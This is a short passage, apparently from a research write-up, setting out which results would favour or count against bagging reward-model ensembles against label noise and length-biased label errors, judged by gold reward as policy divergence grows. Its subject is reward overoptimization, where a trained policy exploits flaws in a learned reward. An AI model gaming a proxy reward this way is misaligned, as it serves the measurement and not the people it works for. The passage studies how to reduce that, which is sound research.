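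The result would favour bagging if, with random label errors, the chosen fraction produced a higher gold reward than the seeds-only ensemble of the same size, especially at divergences where the seeds-only ensemble was already past its peak. It would count against bagging if no fraction below 1 did better, or if the larger single model matched the best ensemble. If small resamples helped just as much when the errors favoured longer responses, reduced sampling error could not be the main explanation.
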